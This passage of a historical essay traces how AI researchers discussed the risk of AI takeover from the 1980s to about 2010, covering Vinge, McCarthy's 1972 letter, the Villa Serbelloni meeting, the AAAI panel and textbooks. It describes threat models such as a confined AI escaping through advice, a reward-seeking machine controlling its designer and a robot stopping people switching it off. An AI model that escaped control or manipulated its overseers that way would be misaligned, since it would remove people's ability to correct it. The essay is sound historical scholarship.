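In 1984, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, raised a problem like Wiener's. He wrote that people would find it hard to make an intelligent machine do what they want, because they are bad at saying what they want. Minsky was one of the most important people in AI, but he made this point in an afterword to a science-fiction story, Vernor Vinge's *True Names*. Jack Schwartz and Ray Solomonoff also wrote in the 1980s about the upheaval that machine intelligence might bring, and Schwartz thought it could overwhelm humanity.

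In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence but recommended building them anyway. He argued that machines merely as clever as people would have "enormous advantages" in competition with them, but that humanity also faces other threats, such as a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expansion of the sun. A larger and more capable culture is better at spotting and surviving these disasters, and the worst ones are rare, so a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of lasting for ever. Moravec thought it would need intelligent machines to grow that fast. However, if the machines replace people, the culture that survives may include no humans. Moravec's title suggests that he could accept machines as humanity's descendants, but a reader who cannot will find that the argument recommends the outcome they want to prevent.

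In 1993 Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, considered the idea of locking the machine up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge argued that a prisoner with years to plan could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. As in Good's 1970 story, the machine escapes by giving advice that people want to follow. Burden and colleagues note that Vinge drew heavily on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and openly discussed the physical extinction of humanity.

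### Who answered whom

Muehlhauser believes that these ideas developed gradually as they "passed from mind to mind". Some of them did. Lukasiewicz borrowed Good's vocabulary, Minsky was writing about Vinge's story, and Vinge built on Good. But Turing and Wiener both went back to Butler, a Victorian satirist, rather than to any later writer. The long reference list in Good's 1962 essay includes Turing's 1950 philosophy paper and Samuel's technical paper on draughts. It leaves out Wiener's article and Samuel's reply, although both had appeared in *Science* two years before and the essay deals with the same objection. If even Good left out that exchange, people working on the question were probably not expected to know it.

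Critics were slow to respond to the later authors and did not examine their arguments closely. Ten years after Vinge's essay, the astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century*, placed him and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity, the runaway progress they predicted, to the Christian expectation of the Rapture. Burden and colleagues think his scepticism reasonable, since these authors had neither a formal theory nor observations to support such large claims. That is fair, but Rees's comparison does not show where Good's argument fails. Samuel's reply to Wiener had weaknesses, but he at least said which of Wiener's assumptions he rejected.

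Muehlhauser's timeline is the usual starting point for showing that the danger has a long history. He was running the Singularity Institute at the time, so he was not a neutral compiler, and he included only ideas that were both significant and new. The timeline leaves out authors who repeated old warnings and those who considered the matter and were not worried, so it cannot show how much discussion there was or whether it leaned towards worry. Even so, the list is short, with thirteen dated entries for the 130 years from 1863 to 1993. Three of them belong to Good, and another four rest wholly or partly on a play or a work of fiction.

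A commenter complained that most qualified people were sceptical and that Muehlhauser had produced a "cherry picked set". Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993. The commenter answered that nobody bothers to refute an idea before it becomes popular, just as nobody argued against God before there were believers. Another reader pointed out that Muehlhauser had meant the question seriously and that the complaint needed actual critics to support it.

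Samuel had already given at least one good answer when he criticised Wiener in *Science* in 1960. He was not discussing an intelligence explosion, but his claim that a machine has only its programmer's intentions would count against most of the writers on the list. Nobody in the discussion mentioned him, and Wiener's article is missing from the timeline as well. The researcher who compiled the history of the danger in 2012 had assistants and was paid to work on it, yet left out the clearest debate about it between two eminent scientists. If the field had had a textbook and a journal, its students would have read both papers in their first year.

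## Two meetings of AI researchers on long-term dangers, 1972 and 2009

Good probably never got his association, but AI researchers met as a group at least twice before 2015 to discuss whether their work might endanger humanity. In June 1972, ten men spent five days at a villa on Lake Como in Italy. In 2008 and 2009, a panel of twenty-five exchanged views for several months and then met for a weekend in California. If AI researchers reached a considered judgment about AI takeover in those years, these meetings are the most likely places to find it.

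### Villa Serbelloni, June 1972

Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, organised the first meeting. He and Good had been close friends as wartime codebreakers. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructs the meeting from Michie's papers and those of the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded it and lent its villa.

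Michie approached the foundation in August 1970 and took almost two years to arrange the conference. He had written little on the subject himself, so he sent the foundation a paper by Richard Gregory, an experimental psychologist who had worked with him at Edinburgh. Gregory argued that a new technology's most important effects often have causes that nobody notices at the time. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and people fell ill. He also argued that whether a machine should ever act as a judge was a moral question, which nobody could settle by adding up good and bad outcomes. The foundation consulted the scientist Jacob Bronowski, who replied that a conference of the same standard as the paper would deserve support.

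Gregory did not attend. Nine of the ten participants worked in machine intelligence or computing. The tenth, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, was a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject, and Michie invited him as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife Jean, a psychologist, also came to the villa, but the organisers counted her among the wives and gave her no place on the panel. William Olson, who ran the villa, wrote afterwards that the group had badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

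The reading list was just as narrow. Michie circulated Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine and a recent article by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, but also two technical papers that did not mention social consequences. Powell points out that Michie left out Wiener's 1960 article. Michie did have a view on the dispute between Wiener and Samuel. In his *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) remarked that Samuel's draughts program had come to play far better than Samuel. He thought this had helped to discredit the cruder versions of "you only get out what you put in", the doctrine Samuel had used against Wiener.

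Michie gave the participants a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. It asked when machines would match adult human intelligence, with choices ranging from five to fifty years, whether intelligent machines would cause human culture to atrophy, and whether there was a significant risk of "an ultimate 'take-over'". A tally would be valuable because it would show what qualified people thought before and after five days of discussion, but Powell reports only the questions, not the ten men's answers. When Michie later polled sixty-seven computer scientists, about half of those who answered called the risk of takeover negligible.

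Cordell Green of Stanford outlined the group's discussion. The group considered that people might lose freedom by transferring decisions to machines, and lose control "through inability to understand complex systems". Networks running a city might disregard human values. Dictators might use intelligent machines, and democratic governments might use them to watch, persuade and coerce their citizens. The group also expected cut-throat international competition to build the machines. A separate list of things that might be good or bad included people merging with intelligent computers into "mixed societies".

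Michie's account in *Nature* concentrated on the cities. Engineers would gradually connect the computers that ran telephones, electricity, traffic, police, banks and hospitals, and later add programs that could plan and decide for themselves. City dwellers might then come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control, which would be a gradual form of takeover. The group suggested that people could audit programs, write other programs to interpret them, and teach users how intelligent systems worked. These ideas were sensible, but almost all of them were for further research. Nobody proposed that the participants should slow down or change what they were building.

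At the end, all ten signed a short conclusion. They agreed that computing and automation were having "a wide range of increasingly important social consequences", but said machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree. They did not commit to further work on the subject.

### McCarthy's letter

John McCarthy, the best-known participant, had organised the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. On 21 April 1972, seven weeks before the meeting, he wrote to Michie and set out in eleven numbered points the position he would argue there.

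He began by granting much of what Turing and Good had claimed. He thought it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than people in every way. Nobody knew how long this would take, since researchers had not made the fundamental discoveries and had probably not even identified the fundamental problems. It might need a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's, and it could take five years or five hundred.

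His third point was that robots and people were unlikely to live together as equals, because a machine as intelligent as a man would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers. This is a simpler route to superintelligence than Good's, because engineers only have to run the same program on better hardware, which they would be building anyway. He assumed, however, that better hardware makes a program more intelligent as well as faster.

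McCarthy nevertheless gave two reasons not to worry. First, he thought machines were unlikely to develop human goals such as freedom or power, because someone would have to program human motivation into them. It would be easier and better to program them to tell people how to achieve their goals "subject to constraints". Second, he thought people could devise safeguards that would let them understand the consequences of following a computer's advice. He thought that with AI they would understand the consequences of their policies much better than they did in 1972, so they were unlikely to hand over decisions to computers and be startled by the results.

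Samuel had made an argument much like McCarthy's first reason, and Wiener's example of the badly instructed bottle factory counts against both. McCarthy's advice-giving machine also depends on someone stating the goals and constraints correctly. McCarthy said people could devise safeguards but did not describe any.

His sixth point was about what he called the largest unknown, how AI would affect human motivation. He asked whether people would still want to do anything if they gained full knowledge of the universe and power limited only by physical law. He also wondered whether there was an infinite amount to discover, and whether humanity would want to occupy the whole galaxy.

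In the seventh and eighth points, McCarthy wrote that a lot depended on how researchers achieved AI. They might come to understand the nature of intelligence and then program computers accordingly, the approach he advocated and expected to succeed. Or they might build a system that improved itself in ways no human understood, which he thought could be dangerous without precautions. He imagined a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button, and noted that it might find controlling the designer easier than "catering to his whims".

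The reward button weakens McCarthy's earlier argument that machines would not seek power, because nobody would bother to give them human motives. This machine has no human motives, but it was built to get its button pressed, and controlling the designer is a good way to achieve that. In two sentences of a private letter, McCarthy had found a reason for a machine to take control that neither Turing nor Wiener had given. He added only that current work of this kind was "too primitive to be dangerous".

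His ninth point was that policy on AI of human level or above could wait until people knew more. He argued that anyone who understood such a system well enough to build it would also understand much more about the consequences of different policies, and that one of the first questions to ask an intelligent machine would be how best to use it. The first argument works only for the approach McCarthy favoured, because people who build a self-improving system without understanding it lack the knowledge he was counting on. The second is close to Good's hope that the machine would tell people how to control it. It also fails for the machine with the reward button, which would give whatever answer got the button pressed.

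McCarthy also considered the suggestion that scientists should refuse help from AI, as mountaineers refuse to land on the summit by helicopter. He replied that humanity had too many urgent problems to give up any method that might help. His tenth point was that AI based on existing knowledge would affect society much as other gains in productivity did. He thought it would matter less than the spread of home computer terminals and the information services connected to them, which was a good forecast for the next few decades. Finally, he doubted that the conference would be much use, writing that "We may just waste each other's time".

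McCarthy attended anyway. Margaret Boden, who has written widely on the history and philosophy of AI, stated in a 2016 book that he refused to join the meeting because he thought it too soon to speculate. Powell corrects her, citing Rockefeller records that list him as an expert speaker. (Powell mistakenly places McCarthy at MIT, but he wrote to Michie on the letterhead of Stanford's computer science department.) But Powell also quotes McCarthy as saying it was "too early to speculate", citing the same page of Boden's book. Those words do not appear in his letter, in which he wanted to postpone policy but speculated about superhuman machines, the motives of a whole civilisation and the settlement of the galaxy.

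### Why the group put the question off

Powell thinks the claim that 1972 was too early was "disingenuous", since the participants had just spent five days predicting the future in detail. She suggests that their real motives were fear of losing their funding and confidence that AI would eventually solve the problems it caused. She associates the first mainly with Michie and the second mainly with McCarthy, and says historians still need to work out how the two combined.

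The threat to funding was real, because the mathematician James Lighthill, who was reviewing British AI research for the government, recommended moving money from building robots to industrial and biomedical applications. He submitted his report in 1972, and it was published in 1973. Michie knew what to expect from it by the time he fixed the agenda. He wrote in February 1972 that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it".

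Powell links this pressure to changes in Michie's plans. In April 1971 Michie had wanted to discuss only threats, such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's intellectual self-image, under the title "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". By the time of the meeting the title had become "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", and Green's outline gave about as much space to benefits as to risks, which a researcher whose budget was in danger had an obvious reason to want. The benefits included computer aids for artists and an "overwhelming" contribution to science.

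The new title is weaker evidence, because Gregory had already called his 1971 paper "Social implications of intelligent machines". Michie was using that paper to raise money for the conference and may have borrowed its title.

The Lighthill report also barely explains why the group postponed the question. Seven of the ten participants worked outside Britain, six in the United States and one in Japan, and Lighthill had no say over their budgets. Powell mentions that the British and American governments were cutting back on basic research, but she does not connect this with anything the American participants did. Michie had the most to lose from Lighthill, yet he tried hardest to keep the discussion going. The signed conclusion would also have been an odd way to defend the field's funding, since funders would have read in it that machine intelligence had not yet developed very far and, at best,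 taken it as a plea for patience.

The evidence for the second motive is much better. McCarthy wrote that AI would help people choose policies, and Green's outline included a similar proposal for computers to check new policies. But McCarthy seems to have been sincere rather than disingenuous, even if his belief was too convenient. It is also consistent to list the dangers of a technology while thinking it too early to regulate it. The participants' real failing was postponing the question without saying who should return to it, or when.

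Michie assumed that they would all return to it. In *Nature* he described the meeting as "an early stage of a study expected to occupy a number of years". He asked for £4,000 to continue it for two years with the same people, though Balfour had warned him that the others showed "rather little support" for the idea. He then tried to bring them together on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find enough money or participants. Increasingly he looked outside the field, inviting an Oxford historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that would cover it. Balfour, the banker, became his main correspondent on the question.

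The participants in the Serbelloni meeting therefore deferred the question. They took the dangers seriously enough to list them, and none signed a statement that the dangers were unreal. Anyone who cited the meeting in 1990 as proof that AI researchers had examined and rejected the possibility of AI takeover would have been wrong.

Judging by McCarthy's letter, researchers should have reopened the question when self-improving systems that nobody understood stopped being primitive. Nobody had the job of watching for this change, but AI researchers did eventually move in that direction. Powell notes that they largely abandoned the symbolic methods of the 1970s in favour of neural networks, which learn from data and are hard to interpret.

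### The AAAI panel, 2008 to 2009

The second group had a stronger claim to speak for the field because it came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the main professional societies for AI researchers. In 2008 AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

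The panel's mandate clearly included takeover. AAAI asked the panel to consider when machines might reach or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", naming Good and Vinge as sources of those concerns. It also asked what people could do in advance, including guidelines for research and policies to constrain how autonomous systems behave. The panel's report was to discuss the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties.

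The twenty-five members included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Oren Etzioni, all prominent AI researchers. Boden was a member too. No member came from Yudkowsky's institute or Bostrom's, though both had existed for years and employed people to think about this question. The members discussed the question by email and telephone for several months, and nineteen of them then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

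Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly for its history. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, to decide how to do such work safely. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (August 2009), Horvitz and Selman said they shared the biologists' sense of social responsibility, but that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had faced a sudden breakthrough, while AI had made steady progress that its own researchers found rather disappointing. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and gave the example of *The Singularity Is Near*, a book and forthcoming film.

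The panel divided its work among three subgroups. David McAllester, a researcher in Chicago, chaired the subgroup on the pace of progress and on control. Another covered ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm and what happens when machines display feelings they do not have.

The remaining subgroup seems to have changed its subject. AAAI listed it as studying the "nature and timing" of potentially disruptive advances. *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, IJCAI's announcement of a one-hour public briefing at a large AI conference in July 2009, described it the same way. A month later, Horvitz and Selman called it the subgroup on "shorter-term challenges" and reported its views on privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and criminals who might use AI to write better computer viruses. They gave no estimate of when machines might match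 people, although its mandate had included timing.

Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on control wanted AI researchers to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and to explain why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted people to focus more on shorter-term problems that they could act on.

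The members did generally support research into better ways to understand and verify how complex systems behave, so as to avoid unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and distinguish different kinds, because they thought technical work could then show how likely each kind was and what risks it carried. This programme is reasonable for a field that has not yet settled a question, but it is hard to reconcile with a campaign to tell the public that the answer is already known.

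The interim report also omits the explanation that the subgroup wanted to share. Horvitz and Selman said the panel had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but they did not identify any step in Good's argument that the members rejected. The only reason they gave for the scepticism was the slow pace of progress.

### Dissent and the missing final report

The panel was sceptical "overall", but at least one important member disagreed. *The Singularity* (2009), a post published at the end of July on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, described a conversation with McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup on control. The post described the singularity as the point when computers out-think people. The panel as a whole doubted that this would happen, but McAllester said that it definitely would eventually. He would not commit to a date, though he said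 it could come within the next couple of decades. Horvitz and Selman recorded that some members wanted more research, but not that any member held a view like his.

Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told the *New York Times* that the meeting had changed his thinking. *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), a blog post, reproduces his explanation from the newspaper. He had arrived very optimistic about AI, and thinking that the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned about such technologies, were "far off in their predictions". He left wanting to be more outspoken, but mostly about privacy, especially the vast amounts of personal data that companies collect.

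A final report was meant to follow the interim one, and the same blogger expected it by the end of 2009. Three years later, the two chairs republished the interim text as a chapter in a book about the singularity, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), and wrote that the final report "has not yet been issued". AAAI's page about the panel has the interim report and the briefing slides but no final report, so the panel probably never produced one.

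The book's editors printed two replies. Itamar Arel thought the report reflected disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough in AI. He argued that one might still come fairly soon, and that dismissing the more extreme scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge's reply was surprisingly mild. He agreed with the panel about improving how people and computers work together, and thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, since more and more people would become involved in it.

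About five years after the meeting, Selman gave a shorter summary of the panel's views in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. Members generally felt that developments in AI needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". They found the warnings that had come from outside AI alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". The slides differ a little from the interim report he and Horvitz wrote in 2009, because they describe putting the matter off, while the report judged the danger unlikely. McAllester could have agreed with the slides, but he could hardly have agreed with the report.

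The panel came closer to a considered verdict than the group at Villa Serbelloni did. Leading researchers with a clear mandate spent months on the subject, and most of them apparently thought a large-scale loss of control unlikely. An outsider in 2010 should have given their opinion some weight. But she had no vote, probability or argument to examine, and some members thought the central term needed a better definition. The society also had an interest in calming the public, and the panel had no members who worked on takeover professionally and could have argued the other side. The panel did more than defer the question, since it said the danger was unlikely, but it did not reach a considered verdict. Its chairs reported the members' general opinion briefly and never fully explained it.

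### After the panel

Selman wrote in the same slides that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years, because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. The main reason was that computers had begun to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades writing programs for reasoning and planning, assuming that perception would come from something else, and they could now start to combine the two. He added that the field had not predicted this advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks before it happened.

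This weakens the panel's reassurance, because the interim report based it only on AI advancing slowly and steadily, and AI researchers turned out to be poor judges of that. That mistake does not show that the danger was real, and Selman reported no consensus on what to do about machines at or beyond human level. But he now wanted AI researchers to agree on safeguards, such as provable limits on what a system can do or separate programs that monitor it while it runs. Michie's group had proposed something similar in 1972 with its programs for understanding programs.

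The panel did lead to something more lasting than Michie's meeting had. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz traces the project of that name, a Stanford study meant to assess the effects of AI for a century, to the panel. Horvitz hoped the study would have an "extended memory and long gaze", but Grosz was presenting it in 2015, after the period in dispute.

AAAI returned to these questions with another presidential panel. Its report, AAAI (2025), draws on 24 researchers, seven of whom had served on the earlier panel, and on a survey with 475 respondents. It has separate chapters on safety and on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce such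 a system, but that was an opinion about methods in early 2025, not about danger.

The safety chapter treats takeover very differently from the 2009 report. Its chairs were Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon and Stuart Russell, who had been urging AI researchers since before 2015 to take the problem of control seriously. They quote Turing's prediction that machines would take control. In support, they argue that goals are hard to specify correctly, which had worried Wiener, and that a capable system would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources. One of their open research questions is what early signs would show that AI systems were escaping human control.

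Conitzer and Russell also explain why philosophers got to the subject first. AI researchers had lost credibility by promising too much several times, so they learned to avoid speculating about the future, and "philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, took over this role". Russell is not neutral about this history, but the explanation appeared in a report by the field's own professional society, and Horvitz and Selman were on the panel.

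## What AI textbooks said

Nearly all AI students in the 2000s used a textbook, while few had probably heard of the meeting at Villa Serbelloni. Textbook authors had to decide what every student must know and how many pages to give each topic. Their choices are useful evidence about the field because lecturers who disagreed could pick a different book.

The book most of them picked was *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which first appeared in 1995, with new editions in 2003, 2010 and 2020. The bookseller Powell's, describing the second edition, puts the number of universities that had adopted the book at over 600, in 60 countries. By 2013 the number was 1,200, according to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.)

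### The list of 2003

Russell and Norvig seem to have added much of their discussion of danger in the second edition. The description at Powell's lists "ethical aspects of AI" last among twelve areas of significant new material. Students who used the 1995 edition presumably read little on the subject.

The new discussion comes near the end of the book, in the chapter *Philosophical Foundations*, after 25 chapters on AI itself. Russell and Norvig say they will consider "the philosopher's agenda for one chapter". The chapter's first thirteen pages cover whether machines can act intelligently and whether they can really think. Russell and Norvig then discuss whether people should develop AI at all. They note that the internal combustion engine brought air pollution and that nuclear fission brought Chernobyl and the threat of global destruction. They write that if the effects of AI are "more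 likely to be negative than positive", researchers have a moral responsibility to redirect their work.

They list six problems that AI seems to pose beyond those of ordinary engineering. People might lose their jobs, their privacy or their sense of being unique. They might have too much or too little leisure time. AI systems might make it unclear who is accountable for what they do. The sixth is "The success of AI might mean the end of the human race."

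From 2003, the most widely used AI textbook named human extinction as a possible result of the field's success. An AI researcher who trained after that date could hardly claim that only science-fiction readers knew of the idea. But Russell and Norvig did not necessarily think every danger they listed was real, since they were willing to argue against items on the list. On jobs, for example, they reply that programs that approve credit card applications have not really displaced thousands of workers, because employing people for the task would cost too much and the jobs would not exist without the programs.

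Their rule about redirecting research is also weaker than it sounds, because it depends only on whether good or bad effects are more likely, not on how large they are. Suppose AI had a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and a 95 per cent chance of making everyone richer. Its effects would probably be positive, so under the rule as worded, researchers would not have to redirect their work. In 1970, Good had based his case for an early start on the size of the effects.

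### A definition that takes the goal for granted

Earlier in the same chapter, Russell and Norvig define AI as the search for the best agent program on a given architecture. An agent program determines what a machine does in response to what it perceives. They point out that there are exactly 2<sup>*k*</sup> such programs for a computer with *k* bits of storage, so in principle a researcher could find the best one by testing them all, though they admit this may not be feasible when *k* is large.

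The definition is meant to replace a vague argument about thinking with an engineering problem. But "best" means nothing until someone chooses how to score the programs, and under this definition the researcher's work starts after that choice. Wiener's bottle factory example was about a badly chosen score. A student who learned AI as the search for the highest-scoring program would have the right tools to understand that example, but could easily assume that choosing the score was somebody else's job.

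Russell and Norvig were impatient with philosophers' questions about machine minds for a similar reason. They compare "Can machines think?" with asking whether machines can swim. English speakers do not usually say that a submarine swims, but this does not affect naval engineers' work. Most AI researchers, they say, don't care whether a program really thinks or only simulates thinking, as long as it works. They immediately add that all AI researchers should be concerned with the ethical implications of their work. The swimming comparison does not apply to those implications, because whether a machine can escape its makers' control matters a great deal to engineers, whatever anyone calls what goes on inside it.

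### The third edition

In their third edition, published in 2009 with a 2010 copyright date, Russell and Norvig introduced the subject much earlier in the book. The blog post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* notes that they mention the singularity on page 12. On page 27 they introduce Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for advanced AI designed to be safe and beneficial, and cite 2008 papers by him and by the researcher Steve Omohundro.

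The same page suggests that most AI research was far from trying to build the machines Good had worried about. Russell and Norvig report that some leaders of the field wanted it to return to its roots and aim for, in the words of the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, "machines that think, that learn and that create". These leaders called their goal human-level AI and held their first symposium on it in 2004, almost half a century after McCarthy's workshop. This fits well with Krueger's recollection that researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. The textbook is better evidence than his recollection, because Russell and Norvig were writing at the time and describing the state of the field, not explaining why it had neglected a danger.

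The main discussion is still in the penultimate chapter, in a section called "The Ethics and Risks of Developing Artificial Intelligence". It again covers six problems, but Russell and Norvig replaced the loss of privacy with the possibility that people would use AI toward undesirable ends. According to MIRI, the first five problems get one or two paragraphs each and the end of the human race gets three and a half pages. Russell and Norvig plainly gave extinction more weight than the other five. They divide the danger into three sources of risk, which is more analysis than the AAAI panel offered in its interim report of the same year. MIRI had an interest in showing that the leading textbook took its subject seriously, but readers can check its page count against the book.

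The whole section takes up about six of the book's 1,152 pages, or roughly 0.5%, and the part on extinction takes up about 0.3%. Russell and Norvig give more than 160 pages to machine learning and fourteen to whether machines can act intelligently or really think. The last chapter has another two pages headed "What If AI Does Succeed?"

Page counts can mislead, since a topic with few results needs few pages. A physics textbook might give three pages to an unsolved problem that every physicist considers important, but physicists would expect some of their students to work on it. In 2010, a student who wanted to spend a career on the subject of those three and a half pages had almost nowhere in AI to do so.

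### Other textbooks

David Poole and Alan Mackworth published *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* in 2010, a year after Russell and Norvig's third edition. The last chapter has a section called *Social and Ethical Consequences*, where they write that autonomous agents might "take unanticipated actions beyond our control". They call such agents a radical change in technology because the agents perceive, decide and act on their own.

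This statement is about loss of control, but Poole and Mackworth do not say how that might happen or how bad it might be. They then turn to driverless vehicles, which they think could lead to robot tanks and automated warfare, though luckily these were "so far, only the nightmares of science fiction". They also describe the benefits at length, drawing on Sebastian Thrun, who served on the AAAI panel. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, and cars that negotiated with each other at junctions might prevent many of these deaths and allow up to three times as much traffic.

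Poole and Mackworth treat machine rebellion as a matter of psychology. They say there is a fear "in our collective subconscious" that robots will become conscious, acquire free will and turn on people, as Frankenstein's monster did. That version of the danger is easy to doubt, and neither Wiener nor Good had relied on it.

Poole and Mackworth do come close to Wiener's argument when they discuss science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws for robots. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires obedience and the third self-preservation, with earlier laws overriding later ones. Poole and Mackworth observe that Asimov's plots often depend on the difference between a literal and a sensible interpretation of the laws, and attribute this to the laws not being written in a formal language. A formal language would remove ambiguity,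 but it would not have solved the problem in Wiener's bottle factory, where the goal was precise and still wrong. Asimov's first law has the same weakness. However precisely someone defined "harm", a robot that had to prevent all of it would have a reason to stop people from smoking, climbing mountains or switching it off.

Poole and Mackworth mention that Bill Joy called in 2000 for a moratorium on robotics, nanotechnology and genetic engineering, because he doubted that people could control them. They do not argue that he was wrong, but say that much of the discussion of robot ethics "presupposes technical abilities that we just do not yet have", and hope that their account of how to design agents will help others write better ethical codes. They defer the question, and their position is close to what the group at Villa Serbelloni had concluded 38 years earlier. The section does not mention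 superintelligence, the intelligence explosion, Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

The fifth edition of George Luger's textbook, also widely used, opens with its broadest material, a section of about seventeen pages called "From Eden to ENIAC" on attitudes towards intelligence, knowledge and human artifice. (ENIAC was an early electronic computer.) The heading suggests a history of an old unease about knowledge, but it does not by itself count as a discussion of takeover. The texts by Patrick Winston, by Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight, and by Nils Nilsson still need to be checked page by page before we can generalize about how AI textbooks dealt with the danger. The comparison between the two books published around 2010 is better supported. One pair of authors spent several pages on extinction, while the other wrote about cars, weapons and robot companions for old people and gave loss of control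 one sentence.

### Mentioned or taught

A defender of the AI profession could say that these books refute the idea that the question was orphaned. In the leading textbook, Russell and Norvig named the danger, cited people working on it and told students they might have a duty to change their research. No editor or group of lecturers forced them to take the passage out, and in the third edition they gave extinction more space than any other danger.

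On the opposing reading, students came across the danger but did not learn to do anything about it. A good way to judge between the two readings is to look at how Russell and Norvig handle a criticism that their field had dealt with. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued for decades that AI as its researchers conceived it could not work. In the 2003 edition, Russell and Norvig set out four of the problems that he and his brother Stuart had raised for machines that learn, and answer each with a technique. For instance, the brothers claimed that neural networks cannot learn without a human trainer. Russell and Norvig reply that unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning do not need one, and refer the reader to the chapters on both. They concede that existing methods for using background knowledge require someone to write that knowledge down explicitly, which the Dreyfus brothers thought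 impossible, and they treat this as a reason to redesign the methods.

A student who worked through those chapters could judge the replies for herself. In 2003 Russell and Norvig could tell students about the problem of keeping control of a machine cleverer than its makers, and where to read about it, but they could not point to a comparable chapter of methods because nobody had developed them. The first organisation devoted to the problem was three years old.

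A lecturer who runs short of time at the end of term can drop the book's last two chapters without harm, because hardly anything depends on them. Leaving out the chapter on probability, by contrast, would make later chapters harder to teach. The philosophy chapter ends with exercises that lecturers could have set, but it is unknown how many did. The number of universities that adopted the book indicates how many students owned the passage on extinction, but far fewer may have read it.

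On balance, the textbooks show that the field recognised the question but did not take responsibility for it. They count against both the claim that AI researchers had never raised the danger and the claim that they had examined it and found it unreal. In 2010, the standard textbook treated extinction as a real possibility.

### Russell's own concern

These passages may reflect Russell's views more than his field's. He later became one of the best-known advocates of working on the danger, and wrote *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (Russell, 2019). If someone else had written the leading textbook, it might have resembled Poole and Mackworth's.

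Russell wrote the textbook with Norvig, however, and they had put extinction on their list by 2003, when it brought them no obvious credit with colleagues. The AAAI panel also knew Good's argument in 2009, but Russell and Norvig were unusual in thinking that every student should come across it. Even so, Russell's comparison with fusion research counts against his own textbook, because the main discussion of AI's dangers in its first three editions came after the techniques or was barely there.

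In the fourth edition, however, Russell and Norvig moved a section on the risks and benefits of AI into the first chapter and renamed the philosophy chapter *Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety of AI*. A course page based on the book has the same title and lists understanding "AI safety and alignment" among its learning objectives (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people actually intend). The one-hour lecture also covers bias, privacy, weapons, the Turing test and the philosophical limits of AI.

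Poole and Mackworth changed their textbook less. In 2010 they apologised that they could "only raise, and skim the surface of" the social and ethical issues. Their second edition came out in 2017, after the Puerto Rico conference and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and they repeated the apology word for word in the corresponding section.

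## Computer ethics and machine ethics

When Poole and Mackworth apologised in 2010 for only skimming the ethical issues of AI, other academics had been teaching computer ethics for more than thirty years and had journals, research centres and doctoral students. A smaller group had been working since about 2005 on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically. An AI researcher who thought that studying the risk of AI takeover was somebody else's job might well have had these people in mind.

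### What computer ethicists studied

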